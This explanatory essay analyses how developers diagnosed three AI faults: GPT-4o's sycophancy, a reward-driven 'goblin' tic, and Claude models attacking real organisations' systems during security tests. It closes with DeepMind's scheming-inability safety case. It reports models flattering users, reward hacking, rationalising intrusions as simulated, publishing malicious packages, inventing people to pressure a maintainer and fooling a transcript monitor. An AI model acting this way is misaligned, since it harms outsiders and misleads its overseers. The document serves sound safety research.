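New scenarios only help with faults that somebody thinks to look for. ChatGPT has had at least two faults that OpenAI wasn't testing for, and users noticed both. In April 2025 an update made it flatter people excessively, and over the following winter it increasingly mentioned goblins. OpenAI traced both faults to reward signals, which are the scores a developer gives a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model's behavior depends on which signals the developer chooses and how much weight each one gets.

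OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April. OpenAI described the updated model as sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

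### What the tests had shown

OpenAI had tested the update on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release the update measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it.

The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. People seemed to like the update, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those who had it were more likely to come back each day.

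This trial sampled the right population, people using ChatGPT for their own purposes, but it didn't measure flattery. Suppose each version gets 10,000 ratings, and 60% are thumbs-up for the old version and 62% for the new one. The difference is almost three standard errors, so it is probably not luck. But users may have preferred the new answers because they were more useful or because they were more flattering, and collecting more ratings would not show which.

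Someone would have to read the answers. Suppose 5% of the old version's answers were flattering and 15% of the new version's were. A reader who checked 300 of each would find about 15 and 45 flattering answers, a difference of four standard errors. This suggests that a big change in flattery would have been easy to detect in a modest sample, if anyone had been grading for it.

The trial may also have been too short. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy compliments at first but trust the chatbot less after a month of them.

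The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model and judge how it feels to use. Some said this one felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The testers were right that something was wrong, though they had no random sample and couldn't have estimated a failure rate.

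OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had tested well. It released the update because trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

### Was user feedback to blame?

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

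A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings carry 15% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, at 0.655 to 0.56. If they carry 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.62 to 0.61. Two changes that each moved 15% of the weight towards users' approval could therefore cause flattery when combined, even if each looked harmless when tested separately.

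The explanation is plausible, but the published evidence for it is weak. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams "discovered the culprit", which was giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's own wording is more cautious. The new reward signal and the other changes all coincided with the flattery. OpenAI also said that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

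To separate the effects of three changes, OpenAI could train a version of the model with each of the eight possible combinations and grade every version for flattery. OpenAI doesn't report such an experiment in either of its accounts, or give the rate of flattery before or after the update. Restoring the old version was an intervention, but it removed all the changes at once.

Restoring the March version also didn't remove all the flattery. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version. A reward signal added in April can't explain flattery in March, though it may explain why the problem got worse. OpenAI had already been using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in some form before April.

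OpenAI trained GPT-5, released that August, to be less sycophantic by scoring its answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of test conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, a reduction of 64%. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

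This time OpenAI graded a random sample of real answers for sycophancy. The card gives no absolute rates, so the 69% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of answers to 3.1%, or from 0.1% to 0.031%. The result is good evidence that OpenAI had made ChatGPT less sycophantic, but GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so it is not good evidence that users' ratings had caused the problem in April.

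### Where the goblins were

The goblin investigation produced more evidence. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained in November 2025 that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. The company started checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes one answer that called ovens "filthy little goblins".

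A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, but OpenAI didn't say how many there were to begin with. Antena 3's *ChatGPT nu mai are voie să vorbească despre goblini, porumbei sau ratoni*, a Romanian report based on BBC News coverage, notes that such large increases may still amount to few answers overall. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time. The numbers also could not show whether the model had changed or people had started talking about different things.

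The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, so OpenAI looked again. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one came with an instruction to use playful language and avoid taking things too seriously. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the others.

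OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't simply copying an internet trend, since that should have affected all personalities more evenly. But this strong correlation still has several possible causes. The playful instruction may be enough to make the model mention goblins, people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games, or training for the Nerdy personality may have taught the model to mention goblins.

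### Comparing the rewards

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others containing neither. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give answers with either word higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets.

Both answers were to the same task, so users' interests could not explain the difference in scores. This is much better evidence than the 66.7%. However, it is not quite Mill's method of difference, because two answers to the same task can differ in more than one word. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the signal may have rewarded the playfulness. OpenAI could check this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in an answer, leaving the rest alone, and scoring it again, but it doesn't report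 doing so.

The company also didn't publish the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with creatures raising the score in 16. If creatures had no effect on the signal and the datasets were independent, chance alone would produce higher scores for creatures in at least 16 of the 21 only about 1.3% of the time. But if OpenAI had examined 50 signals that creatures didn't affect, there would have been about an even chance of finding at least one such result. Coincidence is much less likely because this signal belonged to the personality with all the goblins.

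The reward probably strengthened a habit the model already had. Reinforcement learning can only reward words the model already uses, and Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users had been noticing the creatures for at least a year. OpenAI says training made the habit more common, but that doesn't explain how it began.

An outsider's test shows how easy it is to reject the right explanation. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of trying to get five GPT models to mention goblins, shortly before OpenAI published its findings. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it mentioned no goblins in ten replies about fantasy and adventure. *Goblin Mode* took the results as evidence that training from feedback was not the cause, then conceded the point when OpenAI's explanation came out.

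Ten replies are too few to rule out even a fairly common habit. The habit was using creatures as metaphors, and a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. The researchers therefore tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the instruction. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the habit had transferred to responses without the instruction.

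The company also described how later training could have spread the habit. Developers often reuse a model's own answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. If the reward makes goblins more common in those answers, the next round of training reinforces the habit, with or without the Nerdy instruction. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

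These findings fit the explanation, but a different change in training could also have raised both rates. Training two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without it, would test the explanation directly, but OpenAI doesn't report such an experiment.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a related experiment on small openly available models. They fine-tuned models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, each time under a fixed instruction, and then tested them under other instructions. When the training instruction was the opening line of the Nerdy prompt, the habit hardly spread to other instructions, and the rate of goblin mentions was 62 percentage points higher under the Nerdy line than the average under the others.

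The result changed when the model had first learned the habit without any special instruction. The table shows the share of answers that mentioned a goblin, averaged over three training instructions.

| Goblin training | Under the training instruction | Under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| With no special instruction only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under a special instruction only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
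| With no special instruction, then under a special one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

On its own, training under a special instruction added almost nothing elsewhere, but it added about 22 points when it followed the more general training. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, the reused answers may have done more than the original reward to spread the goblins. But the goblin experiment used small models and trained them on examples to imitate, not with rewards. Rewards can also spread a habit directly. When Zhao and colleagues used them in a coding experiment, a model that had learned to cheat under one instruction cheated just as readily under others, including one that told it not to.

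OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin and gremlin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This intervention changed how people used the model but not how OpenAI had trained it. The drop therefore confirms that the Nerdy setting was producing many of these mentions, but it doesn't show that the Nerdy reward had taught the model to make them.

GPT-5.5 then mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality, so the personality setting can't be the complete explanation. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so we would expect the habit to return if it was already in the training data.

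Bogdanovici points out in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that OpenAI did not report absolute rates, confidence intervals or a breakdown by type of task. The company also did not estimate how much of the effect came from the instruction, the reward, the reused data, or users who had picked up the word from the model and repeated it back.

### What OpenAI could fix

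After finding the likely cause, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was too far along for these fixes, so OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. This suppressed the words but didn't change what the model had learned.

If this explanation is right, models trained after the repair should mention goblins less. GPT-5.5 couldn't serve as a test, and OpenAI gave no figures for a later model. Bogdanovici expects a model without goblins to settle on some other stylistic marker. That could happen if another reward signal still favours playful writing in general, and a search for creature words would miss the new marker. Even if the goblins disappear, OpenAI won't know whether to credit the new rewards or the filtered data, because it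 changed both.

OpenAI could restore the old version of ChatGPT without knowing what had caused the flattery. The explanation was more useful for later releases, because OpenAI learned from it that giving more weight to users' approval could produce flattery, even if people in a trial liked the result. The company began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the A/B tests look good.

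Some failures can be reduced without finding their cause. Zhao and colleagues penalised a model during training for drifting from its original answers when it had no special instruction. In the coding experiment, this reduced cheating from between 42% and 55%, depending on the instruction, to at most 0.2%, without needing to detect the cheating. It also kept most of the model's coding improvement. But the result comes from one small model with one loophole to exploit, and this kind of penalty can't remove a fault the original model already had.

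OpenAI could not learn from either explanation how many other faults ChatGPT had, or how common they were. It looked for goblins because people had already noticed them. OpenAI also traced calculator hacking to a training bug, but all three explained faults are ones that somebody noticed, not a random sample of the model's faults.

More serious problems were harder to see. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 people who had gone through mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, but cases that reach reporters don't show how common such crises are. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. OpenAI could not have worked out that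 figure from what it had learned about thumbs-up ratings. The figure also doesn't show how many of those people had symptoms that ChatGPT caused or worsened.

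## Claude's break-ins during security tests: an explanation revised

In July 2026, Anthropic learned that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. It found this out only by reviewing old transcripts, which it did because OpenAI had disclosed that month that its own models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic published an explanation a week after it began the review, and six weeks later published a different one that put much more of the blame on the models.

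### The four incidents

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

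| Model | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used one of them to get into a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four separate runs, attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model lost access |
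| An internal research model | Lost its target when the test shut it down, then broke into an unrelated organisation's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its target unreachable by accident, then entered an outsider's machine | The model used up its token budget |

Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 case later than the others and has studied it less. The model tried to abandon the task as soon as it lost its target, and tried seven more times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the exercise running.

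### From a faulty test to a faulty model

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). On this account, the models attacked real systems because they believed, arguably with good reason, that the systems were simulated. Anthropic was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

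The test environment clearly contributed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, mistakenly given internet access in one of Irregular's tests, also broke into a real website that shared the fictional company's name. When two developers' models make the same mistake under the same conditions, the conditions are probably part of the cause. But in Mill's terms, the open internet connection may be only one indispensable part of the cause, and the models' own tendencies may be another.

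By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described an operational failure and two failures in the models, and listed several questions Anthropic had yet to answer. The full revision came on 9 September in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It attributes the models' behaviour to biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is already doing) and recklessness (continuing a task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

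### Editing the evidence

The two explanations make different predictions. If Mythos 5 attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, better evidence that they were real should have stopped it.

To test this, the investigators used resampling, the method OpenAI used to replay old conversations, but they also edited what the model saw. They stopped the Mythos 5 transcript just before the model committed to publishing the package, changed the preceding output to make the internet look more real or more fake, and let the model continue for five turns. With the more realistic output, the share of continuations in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of continuations, whichever version it saw.

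This counts heavily against the July explanation but doesn't refute it. When the investigators added a line stating that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. So its view of the situation did affect its actions, but doubt alone was not enough to stop it, which is reckless even if the doubt was sincere.

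The investigators also tried reminding Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects this momentum also biased how the model interpreted new evidence.

Resampling also showed that the research model's good result, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, was probably luck. When restarted from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But if a model that carries on once is likely to carry on again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

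The inserted lines and simulated replies in these experiments may not look quite like the original environment. Each continuation also begins with a long record of the model's earlier behaviour, so some of the misbehaviour may come from imitating that record. Other AI models graded most of the results, and the investigators could not check every grade. Anthropic is therefore more confident in the differences between edited and unedited transcripts than in any single percentage.

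### Reading the same outputs afresh

The evidence for bias comes partly from a simpler comparison. The investigators showed the tool outputs Mythos 5 had received to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the other 27%.

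The gap is enormous, but not all of it is bias. The fresh copies were asked a direct question, whereas the original model was busy with a task. Its prompt also said that the internet was unavailable. A good simulation of the internet would produce realistic outputs, so seeing them gave the model little reason to doubt the prompt.

Mythos 5 went further, though, and tended to treat signs of the real internet as more proof of how elaborate the simulation was. If realistic and unrealistic details both count as evidence of a simulation, no observation can count against it. The model also never systematically tested its assumption that it was in a simulation, even when its plan led it to search for money to pay for a phone number, an odd requirement for an exercise.

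The research model's readings were less one-sided. It classified 31% of the evidence from its main period of deliberation as real, while fresh copies classified 66% of it as real. However, these figures cover only the period when the model was actively investigating the question, which Mythos 5 barely did.

### Asking the model, and looking inside it

The investigators also paused the transcripts and asked the models what they thought was going on. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by the model's 250th action and was near zero when it published the package more than a thousand actions later, even though evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating throughout.

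Mythos 5's answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that its operators would not see. When it admitted some risk and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

This evidence is weak because the wording of a question can change the answer. Opus 4.7 said it had permission to access the real company's system in 75% of its answers. When the investigators then asked who had granted permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. That was correct, but the follow-up almost gave away the answer, so the concession doesn't prove that the model already knew this.

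Analysing the model's activations avoids relying on its answers. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a written description. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. Another tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that normally precede a particular word. Words such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

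Both results are weak support, and Anthropic would not rely on them alone. The autoencoder can invent things, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often it does so. In some of its descriptions of Mythos 5's answers to questions, the model was building a justification for continuing. But the model was writing an argument that its targets were simulated at that moment, so the autoencoder may only have been describing the text.

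### Why Claude's own account was not enough

A model may omit from its chain of thought something that affected its behaviour. It may also report a conclusion accurately without reporting, or being able to report, that it reached the conclusion in a biased way. The investigators found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest, so the second possibility is a serious one. In either case, a transcript that repeats "this is a simulation" hundreds of times is evidence that the model wrote the sentence, but doesn't establish that the belief caused the attack.

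One of Anthropic's own monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, made the same mistake that Anthropic made in its July explanation. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. For the research model, the reasoning helped, since the monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model had not written about the harm it caused. Hiding the chain of thought from monitors therefore can't solve the problem by itself.

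Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than the other two methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The stronger reason to accept the revised diagnosis is that methods with different weaknesses support it. Leading questions can't explain the resampling results, and clumsy edits can't explain why fresh copies read the original outputs so differently.

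### One kind of failure, three explanations

The three models that Anthropic studied closely all attacked real systems, but they did so for different reasons.

| | What it said about its targets | What stopped it in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | They were simulated | An outright statement that the target was on the real internet, or a very recent reminder of the task's limits |
| Research model | They were simulated, which it concluded after long testing | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real, or permission to give up |
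| Opus 4.7 | They were real but part of the exercise | A statement that access was prohibited |

Opus 4.7 is the clearest case. When the investigators gave it a registration record showing that the company had existed for years, the share of continuations in which it acted against the company fell only from 69% to 67%. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the share fell to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information. A firmer note from the operator reduced the share to zero. The model's mistake was about permission, so making the test look more real would not have corrected it.

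The research model had an impossible task and no way to leave it. When the investigators changed its instructions to say that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed, it ended the exercise every time, within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to end the exercise. A working exit might have prevented two of the four incidents, so the September diagnosis adds to the operational explanation without replacing it.

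### No single cause in training

The investigators then looked for the source of the biased reasoning. Milder forms, such as deciding that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% near the end. If training had rewarded the habit, we would expect it to have become more common. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic raises the possibility that models trained mostly in simulations learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

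There is better evidence for a gap in the training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, but trained only one of them on early forms of tasks that reward a model for respecting boundaries, for example by accepting that a task is impossible. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic chose it, and now calls the choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

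A later experiment supports this view. The investigators took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and continued training it on a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, its average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the finished Mythos 5 scored 4.1. The comparison is fair because both versions started from the same copy. But the experiment used more tasks than Anthropic had originally left out, and it measured biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, so it can't show that the discarded version would have behaved better in the actual incident.

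Anthropic also suspects reward hacking, or earning rewards without doing the task as intended. It deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that allowed this. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that version attacked in 38% of runs, while the ordinary models never did. So reward hacking can produce this kind of behaviour, but that doesn't mean it caused these four incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause and doesn't know why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5.

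### Searching 481 million transcripts

The July search for other break-ins covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Most of the runs searched may never have had an open connection, so this figure doesn't measure how often Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them. To estimate that rate, Anthropic would have to count only the runs in which a model could have reached real systems.

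The search was also incomplete. An AI agent had selected the transcripts to examine, and it missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while collecting transcripts for the evaluation organisation METR, and found the Opus 4.6 incident in the missed set. Reading more of the selected transcripts would not have uncovered it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* dates the incident to January, months before the ones already disclosed.

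Anthropic then ran a much broader search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

What we can infer from this about undiscovered incidents depends on the scan's sensitivity, the share of real incidents it would catch. The scan finds an incident only if both stages catch it, so if each stage caught 90% of the incidents that reached it, the scan would catch 81%. Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but a scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still do so about one time in twenty. At that sensitivity, finding four incidents would suggest that the scan had missed four or five more. The known cases are also an easy test, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the scan.

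Checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would hardly help. If 30,000 of them contained no incidents, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the incident rate of one in 10,000, which still allows about 47,000 incidents among the remaining 472 million. Planting realistic examples and counting how many the scan finds would be more useful. If the scan caught all 59 of a varied set, its sensitivity to incidents of those kinds would very probably be above 95%.

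The planted examples should include models that argue persuasively that nothing is real, because the second stage relied on Claude's judgement and that kind of argument had already fooled one Claude-based monitor. The scan did catch the Mythos 5 case, so such arguments did not fool it every time.

### Staging the incident again

Four incidents are too few to compare models, so the investigators built a simulated version of them for Anthropic's automated audits. The model gets a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the permitted systems. A run counts as severely harmful if the model takes an action such as breaking into an outsider's system, planting malicious software or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

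Biased reasoning alone can't explain these differences. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on biased reasoning, yet took severely harmful actions in only 21% of runs. Recklessness may explain some of the gap, or Mythos 5 may be better at carrying out an attack.

The ranking also changes with the scenario. In a separate set of coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing the limits of its environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out of the environment in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models across the replications, but it also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried more often on these tasks, in 70% of runs. The investigators also had other models take over the original transcripts. Opus 5 always declined to continue at the key moment when it took over from Mythos 5, but almost never declined at the equivalent moment when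 it took over from the research model.

Like the blackmail rates, these percentages are not failure rates for deployment, and the AI auditor actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. Evaluation awareness also makes them harder to interpret. In every severely harmful run, the model correctly believed that something was fake. A newer model might behave badly in 31% of simulations because it recognises them, and stop when the systems are real. Or it might wrongly convince itself that something is fake when it is on the real internet, as Mythos 5 did. The replication doesn't show which of these would happen.

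In security tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran that July, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented people to put pressure on the project's maintainer. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection left open by mistake can't explain the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replicated the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

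The researchers also edited the summary of events they gave the model, to make clear that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this didn't reduce the rate of attacks. That is worse than Anthropic's result, in which an outright statement stopped the original plan. The two experiments differ in the task, the target and the way the model received the information, so they don't show which of these matters.

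Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right as a warning about a model's tendencies, but it doesn't make the 31% a forecast.

### Why earlier tests gave no warning

Before release, Anthropic had never given a model a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. Reweighting the test results could not have made up for this gap. The incidents also took far longer than an ordinary test conversation. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5's included nearly 1,900 actions, which gave the model plenty of time to become set in its assumptions.

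Anthropic had seen milder versions of both faults. It had reported one model rationalising price-fixing in a business simulation, and another searching for users' passwords without permission. So it knew the tendencies existed, but not what they could lead to in a long, impossible task with an open connection. It has since added the replicated scenarios to its pre-release tests, and expects that other gaps remain.

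### METR's investigation

Almost all the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks from September and can be extended.

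METR does not appear to have published findings on these incidents by early December 2026, although it has published other work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed an internal company document from August, using only that document as evidence. A longer METR report in November examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that this report is separate from the investigation of the break-ins.

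According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says such an investigation should establish how the agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how its motives arose from training. Outside experts would need to run the models themselves and examine the training data. For these incidents, they could repeat the resampling with different edits and graders to see how much of the September diagnosis depends on Anthropic's choices.

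## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case and its external review

METR's agreement with Anthropic covers incidents that have already happened, but outsiders can also examine a developer's argument that its model will not cause harm. In May 2025, Google DeepMind published such an argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model, and in April 2026 a group of independent reviewers published a detailed critique. The argument concludes that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer never intended) because it lacks the necessary abilities. It does not estimate how often the model will misbehave.

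### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. For the medicine company's chatbot, the claim might be that the wrong-dose rate is below 0.3%, and the evidence would be the 2,000 transcripts. The argument is the reason the transcripts support the claim, for example that the company drew them at random from the conversations it wants to predict.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and classified arguments partly by the reasoning they use. An inductive argument generalises from test results, so it is only as good as the tests' coverage. An abductive argument explains why something went wrong and shows that a repair dealt with the cause. In their example, an AI system kept crashing after long use, and the engineers suspected a memory leak, corrupted data or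 overheating. They found the leak and fixed it, and the crashes stopped.

A decision to release a system often needs both abductive and inductive arguments. An abductive argument about the misprinted leaflet would justify correcting it, but releasing the corrected chatbot would also require an inductive argument from a new sample. Lee and colleagues say a mature safety case should state which kind of reasoning supports each claim, and how it checks the step from a suspected cause to test results after the repair.

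Google DeepMind's case is an argument from inability, meaning an argument that a system cannot do serious harm. Lee and colleagues class such arguments as mainly deductive. For example, we can know without sampling its behaviour that a system with no network connection cannot send data over a network. Such reasoning works well for limits that engineers impose. But a language model's abilities emerge from training, and its developer discovers them by testing. The claim that a model lacks an ability is therefore usually a generalisation from tests, even if the rest of the argument is deductive.

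### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. According to Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, it has two branches. The first is that a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight unnoticed, and the model would need to match the most skilled humans at it. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances, and the model would need at least a basic level of it. The second branch is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of them.

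| Step | Kind of reasoning |
|---|---|
| Causing severe harm requires both abilities | Causal premise |
| A model with these abilities would do well on the tests | Causal premise |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on the tests | Generalisation from repeated attempts at each test |
| It lacks at least one of the abilities in deployment | Generalisation from a sample of tasks |
| It cannot cause severe harm | Deduction from the steps above |

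If the first premise is true, Google DeepMind doesn't need to know whether the model has bad goals, which are much harder to test for than abilities. It can also run a few ability tests instead of searching millions of conversations for a catastrophe that might happen once.

Having two abilities to test also helps, because the model only has to lack one. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the model lacks the stealth and 80% sure that it lacks the awareness. If these judgements are independent, the chance that it has both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the assessor can be 96% sure that it lacks at least one. But a single fault could make both sets of tests misleading, for example if the model did badly on purpose, and in the worst case confidence would fall to 80%. If the assessor is also only 90% confident in the first premise, and doubts about it are independent of doubts about the abilities, the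 argument gives the conclusion between 72% and 86% support.

### Sixteen tests

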